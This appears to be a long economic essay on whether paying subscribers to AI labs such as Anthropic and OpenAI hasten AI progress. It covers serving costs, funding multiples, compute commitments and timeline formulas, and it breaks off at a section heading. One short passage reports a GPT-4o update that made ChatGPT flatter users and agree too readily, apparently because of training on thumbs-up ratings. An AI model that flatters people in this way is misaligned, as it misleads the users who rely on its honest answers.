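Suppose Nora and Felix each pay a lab $20 a month for the same plan, and it costs the lab 15 cents to serve a dollar's worth of tokens at API prices. Nora asks a few questions a day and uses $10 worth of tokens a month. She costs $1.50 to serve, so the lab keeps $18.50. Felix runs coding agents most evenings and uses $200 worth a month. He costs $30 to serve, so the lab loses $10 on him. The lab breaks even on a subscriber who uses about $133 worth of tokens a month.

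Willison, a software developer, is a real customer like Felix. In May 2026 he was paying Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each. Over 30 days he had used about $1,200 worth of tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and $980 worth in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. At 15 cents per dollar, serving his Claude use would have cost Anthropic about $180, or $80 more than he paid. But 15 cents is an average over all Anthropic's sales. If metered tokens cost only 8 cents per dollar to serve, Anthropic roughly broke even on him.

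Most subscribers can't be like this, because Anthropic's total serving bill is too small. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* reports that metered use brought in $13.1 billion of the first half's revenue and subscriptions the other $3.2 billion. Even if subscribers had caused the entire $2.38 billion serving bill, subscriptions would have left about $0.8 billion, or 25 cents per dollar, which is $5 from an average $20 payment. The true figure is higher, because metered customers also cost something to serve.

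The same reasoning gives a much narrower range for metered customers. Even if they had caused the whole bill, the lab would still have kept 82 cents of each dollar they paid. Felix's problem can't arise with them as long as the price per token is above the cost, because a customer who uses ten times as much also pays ten times as much.

Office staff at companies fall in between. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each user of Claude's Enterprise plan who doesn't write code (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). At the average margin, the lab would keep about $64 of $75, more than three times what it keeps from Nora. A manager who buys Claude for a hundred such employees may therefore matter more than three hundred customers like Nora.

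### When the chips are already in use

These calculations treat serving a customer as a cash expense. But in the short run, the lab has already paid for its chips, so the real cost of serving a customer depends on what those chips would otherwise have been doing.

Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says customers consistently want more than it has. So when Felix starts his agents, he may be using chips that a researcher wanted for an experiment. Until more chips arrive, his subscription could slow research, even though it brings in money.

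But the lab could instead make other customers wait or charge them more, or rent extra chips at short notice. The table shows the lab's monthly gain or loss in each case, valuing research time at the cost of the chips. It assumes that short-notice chips cost twice as much as usual (the S-1 says only that they cost "significantly more").

| Where the chips come from | Nora, who uses little | Felix, who uses a lot |
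|---|---|---|
| They were idle | $20 better off | $20 better off |
| Research | $18.50 better off | $10 worse off |
| Extra chips rented at short notice | $17 better off | $40 worse off |
| A customer paying API prices | $10 better off | $180 worse off |

Nora leaves the lab better off in every row. Even if all her chip time comes from research, she uses $1.50 worth and pays $20. The conflict over chips is therefore unlikely to reverse her effect on research, although it can reverse Felix's. It can still delay hers, because the lab may have to wait before it can turn her money into compute.

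Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides chips between customers and researchers, but the evidence suggests that customers did not displace research over the year as a whole. As demand surged, serving fell from 44% to 27% of compute spending, while research and internal use rose from at least 51% to at least 66%. Research compute grew about fivefold in a year. Before the filing, Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving, which puts research at 60% and fits the same trend. These are shares of spending, not of chip time, and research might have had even more compute without the customers.

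Instead, customers seem to have had less compute than they wanted. When Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent SpaceX's Colossus data centres, it said the deal would let it raise the usage limits on Claude Code and the API. Willison takes this to mean that the new chips were for serving customers, not training models. If so, the limits had been holding down customers' use until then. Higher prices also held it down somewhat. Willison estimates that Opus 4.7, released in April, cost about 1.4 times as much to use as the model before it.

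Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term rentals of extra chips in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill for the period. This helped push it back into a loss, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Renting chips this way protects research in the short run, but it uses up money that could have paid for more research later.

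Prices then began to fall, which is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic was still using high prices to limit demand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Competitors had been cutting their prices, and Anthropic may have had to follow. Its new models were also cheaper to run. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, without reducing its margins.

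Serving some customers probably does take chips away from research. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic assigns capacity to wherever it is most productive, and a company that does this will sometimes decide that a large customer is worth more than another experiment. But it would make that choice for the revenue, and a $20 subscriber who runs agents all night brings in little.

That also limits how much someone can slow a lab down by subscribing and using the service as much as possible. Plans have usage limits, and a lab that loses money on heavy users can lower them. Digiday notes that subscribers who reach their limits can move to a more expensive plan or pay for extra use. Felix would then pay more like a metered customer, and the lab would make money on him again.

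### People who pay nothing

Tom's Hardware estimates that free users cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, which is about 7% of its compute bill, or four cents per dollar of revenue. The Decoder's figures imply that free users cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue in 2024, when Anthropic's margin was minus 94% without them and minus 109% with them.

Free users matter more to OpenAI. In early 2026, roughly 850 million of ChatGPT's weekly users had no consumer subscription. OpenAI has not published how much it spends on serving them.

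Claude carries no advertising, but ChatGPT does. According to The Information, OpenAI told investors it aimed for about $2.4 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and nearly $11 billion in 2027. Those targets come to about $2.80 and $13 a year per person, spread over 850 million people. The $1 billion run rate OpenAI had reached by August 2026 comes to about $1.20 a year per person.

Even light use can cost more than that. If a free user uses a dollar's worth of tokens a month, and OpenAI's serving costs are like Anthropic's, that person costs $1.80 a year to serve, and OpenAI loses about 60 cents a year on them after advertising. If they stopped using ChatGPT, OpenAI would save a little money and have slightly more chips for other things.

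Boycotting the free version on these grounds works only if the person would never have paid. OpenAI gives the service away partly because it hopes some users will subscribe, and about one in eighteen of its weekly users had done so by early 2026. At $20 a month, those subscriptions average about $13 a year per weekly user, far more than it costs to serve someone who uses ChatGPT lightly. People also recommend ChatGPT to friends and employers, and a large audience helps OpenAI attract advertisers and investors.

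Leaving ChatGPT probably hurts OpenAI if the user might subscribe one day or often persuades others to use it, but probably helps OpenAI slightly if they block adverts, will never pay and tell nobody about it. Most people can't be sure which description fits them, but on these figures the direct effect is only a few dollars a year, so there is little reason to worry much about it while paying $240 a year for a subscription.

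### Conversations as training data

Customers can also give a lab their conversations, which it may use to train later models. Whether they do depends more on the type of account than on how much they pay.

Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer agrees, and it applies the same rule to its business plans. In 2025, however, it could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, both free and paid, unless the user turned this off.

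Anthropic used to leave most consumer conversations out of training. In August 2025 it announced that people with free, Pro and Max accounts would have to choose whether to allow training on their conversations, and the notice had the switch set to "on" by default. The choice also covered Claude Code sessions on those accounts. If users agreed, Anthropic could keep the data for up to five years. The change did not apply to its business plans or its API.

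Google's 2025 rules for personal Gemini accounts were similar. It could use conversations to improve its models if the user left activity saving on. It promised companies that paid for Workspace, its office software, that it would not train its general models on their data without their permission. Payment did make a difference for developers, because Google could use what they sent through the free version of the Gemini API to improve its products, but not what they sent through the paid version.

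A company that spends $1 million on Claude may therefore give Anthropic no training data, while someone on a free account may give it years of conversations. A subscriber who cancels but keeps using the free version stops paying Anthropic but still gives it data. Subscribers who want to keep paying but withhold their data can turn off training in the settings at no charge.

It is harder to say how much such data helps. The best-known evidence comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI took requests that customers had typed into an online version of its API, hired people to write good answers to some of them, and had them rank the model's answers to others. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI learned from the requests what people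 wanted from a model, but the hired workers supplied the answers and rankings, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the customers' requests.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reported a more direct benefit in September 2025. Its editor suggests the next piece of code, and programmers accept or ignore the suggestion. Cursor trained a new version of its model on these customers' choices. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. These are the company's own figures, and they cover one narrow task.

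Feedback from users can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. It said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people often like answers that agree with them.

These cases suggest that customers' data helps make a product more pleasant or useful, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it brings more capable AI systems sooner. Coding sessions are probably the most valuable data for building more capable systems, because running the code often shows whether the model's answer worked. But one person's sessions are a tiny part of what a lab collects, and the lab can also pay people to write programming tasks or generate them automatically. For someone on a personal plan like Nora's, the money the lab keeps, $18.50 in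 her case, probably contributes more than the data does, though nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two.

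## How revenue brings in investors' money and computing capacity

Customers' payments can also raise a lab's spending by attracting outside money. Investors can't know what a lab will earn in 2030, but they can see its current revenue and how fast it is growing. Lenders and chip suppliers look at the same figures before they finance a data centre. If sales attract outside money, a lab's dependence on investors is a reason to think its customers matter more.

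In a LessWrong discussion in 2024, one user guessed that the money from chatbot subscriptions was probably irrelevant to a lab's profitability, and that the larger benefit was showing growth and "willingness to pay". On this view, Felix helps the lab even though he costs it more than he pays, because investors see his $20 only as part of total revenue.

Long replied that a lab raises what it needs whatever its subscribers do. Many investors also have reasons other than current sales to invest. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, when it had no customers. Mowshowitz reads its 2026 prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. Someone who buys shares because of that plan cares about sales mainly because they keep the company going until AI systems can do this.

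### From sales to new capital

A simple formula covers the indirect route:

**extra spending = extra yearly revenue × marginal valuation multiple × share of valuation raised as new capital**

A valuation multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. The marginal multiple is how much one more dollar of yearly revenue raises the valuation. The last term is the fraction of the company that new investors buy.

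If customers start paying a lab an extra $1 million a year and the marginal multiple is 10, the lab's valuation rises by $10 million. If the lab then sells 7% of itself, it raises $700,000 more than it otherwise would have, on top of whatever it keeps from the $1 million.

At the listing price of $83 a share, The Tech Portal values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that people such as employees and noteholders can still claim. Third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to $67.8 billion a year, so the average multiple of value to annual revenue is about 22.

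Other reasonable choices of valuation and revenue give very different multiples. The shares already issued were worth $1.1 trillion, or 16 times revenue. The fully diluted multiple is 19 using the $80 billion run rate that Sacra gives for October, and more than 42 using the roughly $35 billion in revenue Anthropic had booked over the previous twelve months. Multiples from two articles are therefore comparable only if both writers divided by the same measure of revenue.

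The choice makes no difference if one uses the average multiple in the formula, because valuation cancels out. Valuation divided by revenue, times new capital divided by valuation, is new capital divided by revenue. Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion in November, or $1.73 per dollar of annualized revenue. This average doesn't show how much more it would have raised if revenue had been a dollar higher. That depends on the marginal multiple, which is the hard part to find.

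### Does a lab sell a fixed share of itself?

The formula assumes that a lab sells the same fraction of itself at any valuation, while Long assumes that it raises the same sum. Anthropic's funding history fits the first assumption better.

| Date | Valuation | Latest run rate | Multiple | New money | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $2 billion | 31 | $3.5 billion | 5.7% |
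| September 2025 | $183 billion | $4 billion (July) | 46 | $13 billion | 7.1% |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $9 billion (January) | 42 | $30 billion | 7.9% |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 | $65 billion | 6.7% |
| November 2026 | $1,500 billion | $80 billion (October) | 19 | $117.6 billion | 7.8% |

The valuations up to May come from The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026), the first run rate from NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic closes $2.5 billion credit facility*, and the May run rate from Fortune (2026). The multiples for September and February are somewhat too high because revenue was growing quickly and the run rates were already out of date.

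Anthropic's valuation rose 24-fold in 20 months, and it sold a stake of between 6% and 8% in each of five funding rounds. A company that needed a fixed amount of money would have sold a smaller share each time as its valuation rose. However, Anthropic's plans may also have grown, and five rounds are not enough to rule out that it needed $3.5 billion in one year and $117.6 billion in the next for reasons unrelated to its valuation.

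The September 2025 round is better evidence, because Anthropic had planned to raise less. Weber and Renbarger (2025) write in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* that a $5 billion fundraise became $13 billion and could probably have been larger. They attribute investors' enthusiasm to revenue growth. Together with the enlarged share sale in November 2026, this suggests that Anthropic accepts much of the money investors offer.

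The formula also assumes that a lab spends what it raises. Anthropic had most of its investors' money in the bank even before it listed, so some of the extra spending may come years later or never.

### Why one more dollar adds less than the average

Bankers often value a company by applying the valuation multiples of similar listed companies to a forecast. According to Euronext, the companies they considered for Anthropic were Palantir, valued at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and Cloudflare, both valued at 41.6 times. Anthropic first hoped for a valuation of more than $2 trillion, based partly on its own forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Today's sales therefore affect the valuation mainly by changing how much revenue investors expect in the future.

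At a valuation of $1.5 trillion and forecast 2028 revenue of $195 billion, investors are paying about $7.70 for each dollar of that revenue. If a new customer adds a dollar of yearly revenue now and is still paying it in 2028, the forecast should rise by a dollar and the valuation by about $7.70.

An extra dollar of revenue today adds the full $22 to the valuation only if investors assume that revenue will nearly triple by 2028 from whatever level it has reached now, so that the dollar adds $2.88 to the 2028 forecast. That assumption doesn't fit a subscriber on a $20 plan, who won't be paying $58 a month in 2028 merely because Anthropic has grown. Most of the expected growth comes from new customers, greater use by businesses and models that don't exist yet. If the subscriber's plan stays at $20 and they have an even chance of cancelling before 2028, the dollar adds less than $4 to the valuation.

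The average is easier to defend for business customers. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's qualifying customers as a group spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as they had a year earlier. That measure leaves out fixed-price consumer plans. This gives investors good reason to pay more for a dollar of revenue from metered business use than for a dollar from subscriptions.

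Comparing the two largest labs also gives a low figure, about $5 of extra valuation per dollar of extra revenue. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $113 billion more than OpenAI's $852 billion, and Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $22 billion higher than the $25 billion OpenAI had passed in February. The comparison is crude because the companies count revenue differently and ChatGPT has far more users, but it shows that investors don't simply multiply revenue by a standard number.

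Growth also doesn't explain why investors value some companies more highly than others relative to their revenue. Tunguz's *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months* put Anthropic's value at 17 times the next year's expected revenue when its annualized revenue was $30 billion. The multiple for Palantir was 49, although Anthropic was growing nearly three times as fast. Tunguz attributes the discount partly to Anthropic's capital needs and uncertain profits. Investors value a company's revenue less if they expect it to spend most of that revenue on chips.

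A marginal multiple of 4 to 8 therefore seems more reasonable for an ordinary subscriber than 22. In a funding round where the lab sells 7.8% of itself, each dollar of yearly revenue would then bring in about 30 to 60 cents of new capital. Nobody has measured this directly, and the estimate could be too low if investors take a good quarter as a sign of years of faster growth.

Anthropic raised money three times in 2026, so a steady customer's payments may help it attract investment more than once. But that year was unusual, and a listed company with around $250 billion in cash has less reason to sell shares every few months.

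### What happened in October 2026

The closest thing to a test of how much each extra dollar of revenue adds to a valuation came just before Anthropic's listing. On October 14, Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue had risen 45% to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the second quarter. CNA's *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say* reports that some investors were disappointed and began discussing a valuation of about $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion.

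Nobody has published how much revenue investors had expected before the $500 billion fall in the valuation, so calculating a multiple from it requires an assumption. If they had expected growth of 70%, revenue fell short by about $2.9 billion for the quarter, or $11.7 billion over a year. If that shortfall caused the whole fall, each dollar of missing annual revenue lowered the valuation by about $43, a marginal multiple twice the average.

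It almost certainly didn't cause the whole fall. Technology shares were dropping worldwide at the time, and investors were worried about how much AI companies had borrowed. The Daily Upside's *Anthropic’s IPO Stares Down a Wobbly AI Trade* reports that OpenAI, which had asked for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, was close to accepting $1.2 trillion. If we treat OpenAI's 14% cut as the market's effect and remove that effect, about $214 billion of Anthropic's fall remains, and the multiple drops to 18. This correction is doubtful too, because an asking price is partly a bargaining position and OpenAI's sales were also lower than earlier reports had suggested.

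Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's expected value in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell by only about 4% after the revenue news. For a $2 trillion company, that is a fall of $80 billion, or about 7 times the revenue shortfall. He thinks the fall was small because people already knew that Anthropic's models had lost ground to competitors. If so, the price already reflected part of the shortfall before the announcement, and the multiple of 7 is too low.

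The same episode can therefore support any figure from 7 to 43, even if we accept the invented 70%. The lower figures are more believable because they exclude at least some of the general fall in AI shares. But they still combine the effect of lost sales with the effect of bad news about the models. Investors may have lowered their valuation of Anthropic because weak sales suggested weak models. A customer who cancels for some other reason would have the same effect only if investors couldn't tell the difference.

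Valuations can also move by similar amounts without any news about sales. On the morning Anthropic's shares began trading, The Tech Portal reported informal prices of $100 to $107, compared with the $83 set the night before. The difference added at least $300 billion to the company's fully diluted value.

The lower valuation may not have cost Anthropic any money. In October, when investors were already talking about $1.5 trillion, it hoped to raise between $60 billion and $100 billion from the public, and its sale came to $93.5 billion. This looks more like Long's lab, which decides on a sum and accepts whatever dilution that requires. OpenAI, by contrast, announced only $11 billion in November from a round that The Daily Upside had expected to bring in about $30 billion. Unless more follows, OpenAI's round shows that a lab can fail to raise the money it wants even at close to its asking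 price.

### Lenders and suppliers

Much of the money for new chips comes from loans to companies other than the AI labs themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion data centre programme. Lenders have since provided nearly that amount.

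About $34.5 billion of it is for the first of the chip-leasing deals that Broadcom backs. Anthropic will rent Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for five years, and its rent will repay the loans. Broadcom's guarantee covers part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of that $30 billion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and is repaid last.

Another $15.2 billion is paying for buildings at five sites. A company called Fluidstack will rent the space and sublease it to Anthropic, and Google is guaranteeing some of the payments.

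Lenders agreed to much of this early in 2026, before Anthropic's sales took off, relying on expected sales and on the credit of Broadcom and Google. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of compute in the near term. If that is right, one more dollar of revenue does little to increase borrowing, since Anthropic could already borrow enough. But lenders were willing partly because they expected revenue to keep growing. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co said in TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026) that investors are making "quite a concentrated bet" that two companies can generate enough revenue to support all this borrowing.

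One of Anthropic's agreements explicitly links its sales to its cost of borrowing. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to help pay its rent. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate is 9%, but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, in which case Broadcom may also convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount. If Anthropic had issued all the notes, missing the targets would add almost $1.7 billion a year to its interest payments. As with the racks of chips, a single subscriber has a tiny chance of making a very large difference, in this case by determining whether Anthropic meets a target.

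Lending continued after AI shares fell in October. On October 26, Blackstone and three banks agreed to provide $63 billion for more Broadcom chips, which Anthropic will lease from 2027. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) quotes a warning from the ratings agency Moody's that Broadcom's risk would grow if it supported several such deals in a short time. Suppliers can guarantee only so much, and as they approach that limit, lenders will have to give more weight to the lab's own sales.

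### Ordering compute before the customers arrive

Anthropic buys most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much its customers will want by then. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has called the range of possible answers a "cone of uncertainty". Anthropic turns customers away if it orders too little and pays for unused computers if it orders too much.

The guesses depend heavily on recent demand. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* describes what happened after Claude Code became popular in 2025. Anthropic ran short of compute, limited free use and raised some prices. It then signed dozens of contracts with cloud companies, chipmakers and former cryptocurrency miners. It expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and hoped to double that in 2027. (Labs measure data centres by the electricity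 they use, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

Anthropic is probably the clearest case of customers causing a lab to buy more compute. According to Tom's Hardware, its minimum purchase commitments rose almost fivefold, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026. Its revenue run rate also rose about fivefold between the start of 2026 and May. But after June it signed roughly $245 billion more, this time including leases, while its sales growth was slowing. Anthropic was evidently ordering for the demand it expected in later years rather than responding to one slower quarter.

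By November, Anthropic's commitments had reached $895.4 billion. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within twelve months, which is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace, and Anthropic also has to pay its staff. It has enough cash to pay the first year's bills even if sales stop growing, but it can't pay the remaining $825 billion or so without much higher sales or much more outside money.

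Once Anthropic has signed a contract for compute, customers' payments have little effect on how much it receives. It owes Google and Amazon minimum sums whether or not it uses their chips. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a draft quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If customers leave, Anthropic still gets the chips and could use them for research. Lower sales might therefore give research more compute for a year or so, although Anthropic would have less money for everything else.

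Sales can affect Anthropic's more flexible computing arrangements sooner. Anthropic can rent extra chips at short notice, and it can leave its contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. That contract has grown to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so whether to keep it is a large decision, which Anthropic would make with recent sales in view. Outside these arrangements, a payment made in November 2026 mostly affects orders for capacity that arrives in late 2027 or 2028.

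More money doesn't always get capacity built sooner, either. TeraWulf, which is building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York, had to compete for electricians with the builders of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium. Both companies then looked for travelling electricians from other regions, at a higher cost. Some of the extra revenue will go on higher prices for the same buildings.

### Why the published totals disagree

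Articles about Anthropic's commitments give totals from $265.6 billion to more than $900 billion. Some of the difference comes from new contracts, but much of it comes from what each writer counted. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, for example, adds capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031.

| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
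| $265.6 billion | Tom's Hardware | Minimum purchases at the end of June 2026, without equipment leases |
| At least $518 billion | CNA | Six partners over a decade, from an earlier draft; about 80% is fixed |
| $542–567 billion | UA.News | Agreements with suppliers plus $125–150 billion of reserved capacity |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | All the deals named in the S-1, including maximums and estimates |
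| $895.4 billion | The Tech Portal | Purchases and leases in the November 2 filing |
| $900.9 billion | Observer | Purchases and leases in the November 10 filing |

Comparing figures from different rows can suggest a false trend. UA.News also gives a figure of $417 billion for the end of 2025, when Tom's Hardware counts only $55 billion of minimum purchases. Anthropic's commitments by November would be roughly double the first figure or 16 times the second. Neither comparison is sound, because the November total includes leases that the $55 billion leaves out, and the $417 billion may include agreements signed after 2025.

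### Which came first, revenue or compute?

OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company commits capital "in tranches" (instalments) "against real demand signals". If OpenAI does release money for data centres as demand appears, Long's fixed budget does not describe how it buys compute.

Friar also published three years of figures:

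| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 gigawatts | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

Friar explains this striking match by saying that compute and revenue each drive the other. She writes that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought in customers faster, but also that revenue pays for the next round of compute. The first explanation makes customers less important, because if OpenAI was selling everything its chips could serve, one more subscriber partly took the place of another and added little revenue. The second gives subscribers more reason to worry, because it means their payments help fund more compute.

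Three pairs of numbers are too few to tell the two explanations apart, and better models could have raised both numbers by attracting customers and investors at once. The timing does rule out the simplest version of the second explanation, that customers paid for the compute. If OpenAI orders as far ahead as Anthropic, it ordered much of its 2025 compute in 2024, when sales covered only about 30% of its operating costs. Investors therefore paid for those orders, presumably because they expected more customers.

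Friar was also writing to promote the company, and "tranches" may overstate the caution involved. Anthropic's lenders pay out their $34.5 billion in about 16 stages, but each stage depends on chip deliveries, not on growth in Claude sales.

Anthropic's accounts are more helpful here, because its revenue grew much faster than its spending on compute. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue grew 14-fold while the compute bill grew less than fourfold, so extra compute can't explain most of the rise in sales. Demand rose first, and Anthropic met it mostly with chips it had already ordered. It placed its largest orders afterward.

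## How far extra money speeds up research

Customers' payments may lead a lab to order more compute, but that shortens timelines only if more compute lets labs reach a given level of capability sooner. Suppose frontier labs together spend $100 billion this year and $177 billion next year, and what they can build depends only on their annual spending at the time. A system that requires spending of $177 billion a year would then arrive in one year. If customers' payments raise spending by 1% this year and every year after, the labs start from $101 billion and reach $177 billion about six days earlier.

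### From a percentage to a number of days

The general formula is:

**Δt = ln(1 + ε) / ln(G)**

Δt is how many years earlier each level of capability arrives. ε is the lasting rise in spending as a fraction, so 1% is 0.01. G is the factor by which spending grows each year, 1.77 in the example.

If spending grows by a factor of G each year, its natural logarithm rises by ln(G) each year. A lasting increase of a fraction ε raises that logarithm once by ln(1 + ε). Dividing ln(1 + ε) by ln(G) gives the number of years saved. For a 1% increase, with ln(G) = 0.571, that is 0.00995 / 0.571 = 0.0174 years, or 6.4 days.

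A 1% rise in spending saves less time when spending is already growing fast, because the labs would soon have reached the higher figure anyway. TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies will invest about $851 billion in 2026 and $1.15 trillion in 2027. At that 35% growth rate, a 1% rise saves 12 days. It saves less than three days if spending grows nearly fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute bill did. ε and G must describe the same pool of money, since a payment that raises Anthropic's budget by a millionth raises the industry's by much less.

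The rise also has to last, because the effect fades if a customer pays for one year and then cancels. Suppose that progress depends on the total labs have ever spent, and that this total also grows by 77% a year. Spending 1% more for a single year then puts research 2.8 days ahead at the end of that year, but only 1.6 days ahead a year later, because the extra money is by then a smaller share of the total.

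### Progress that extra money does not cause

AI would still improve if labs' budgets stopped growing. Chips get cheaper for the same performance, and researchers find ways to train a model with less compute. A second formula includes this:

**Δt = α·ln(1 + ε) / (α·ln(G) + b)**

α (alpha) is the progress that comes from each unit of ln(spending), where one unit means multiplying spending by about 2.7. b is the progress each year that doesn't depend on spending. The top of the fraction is how much capability the extra money adds, and the bottom is how much capability grows in a normal year. If b is zero, α cancels and the first formula returns. A larger b makes the bottom bigger and leaves the top unchanged, so the same extra money saves fewer days.

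The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining a model's results on many tests into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model gains about 6.5 points for each unit of ln(training compute), so ten times the compute adds about 15 points. The index has also been rising by about 15 points a year, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At any given moment, 1% more money buys roughly 1% more compute if prices hold steady, so 6.5 can serve as α.

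| Assumption | α | Points a year from growing spending | b | Effect of a lasting 1% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending explains all progress | 26.3 | 15 | 0 | 6.4 days |
| Extra money buys only training compute | 6.5 | 3.7 | 11.3 | 1.6 days |
| Extra money also buys more research into algorithms | 13 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 3.1 days |

The simple formula therefore works only if spending matters about four times as much as the measured effect of training compute suggests.

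The 13 in the last row comes from another estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. They assume algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so a model needs a third as much compute each year to reach a given level of performance. Research effort, meaning researchers and the compute they use, is also roughly tripling every year. If that relationship holds, a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, which is worth as much as 1% more training compute. Labs use most of their research compute for experiments, so this row is closer to how they spend money, but the full gain takes time.

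These figures are fairly consistent. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which at 6.5 points per unit should add 9 to 10.5 points annually. Tripling algorithmic efficiency should add about 7 more. The total of 16 to 18 is a little above the 15 that the AI Futures Project uses.

The 6.5 could be too high or too low. It comes from comparing models, and labs that can afford the most compute may also have better staff and data, which would make compute look more useful than it is. But Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones. Labs would then need more compute to benefit from their discoveries, so extra money would matter more.

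### When suppliers have sold out

The formulas also assume labs can buy more compute when they have more money, but in 2026 suppliers couldn't make everything AI companies wanted. An AI processor needs advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data, and a packaging process called CoWoS that joins the two. It also needs a building with enough electricity.

Memory may stay in short supply the longest. SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker, warned in October 2026 that the shortage could last through 2030. Long-term agreements already covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). SK Hynix has a reason to encourage early orders, but the bank UBS also expected one major type of memory to stay in short supply until at least the second quarter of 2028, according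 to TechCentral.

Much of the extra money is going to the suppliers as profit. In the third quarter, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of about 80%. It planned to spend at least 40 trillion won on new capacity in all of 2026, and that minimum is less than half of the one quarter's profit.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and others, was short of capacity too. In June its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, TSMC was considering raising packaging prices by up to 20% and the price of advanced chips by 5% to 10% for 2027. Customers who wanted more than their original allocation might pay up to 25% more. TSMC had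 not confirmed these increases.

If prices rise by 10% because labs are spending 10% more, the labs get no more compute than before. The ε in the formulas should therefore be the rise in compute rather than the rise in spending. If half of a 1% rise in spending goes to higher prices, the 3.1 days become about 1.5 days.

Even labs that have chips may lack somewhere to run them. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), citing The Register, reports that TSMC was sending specialists to the United States to check whether data centres were really being built and would have electricity. By June, developers had reportedly started building only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. Money can pay for a generator or a better grid connection, but local opposition is harder to overcome with money. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American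 data centre projects that developers cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### One lab can take chips from another

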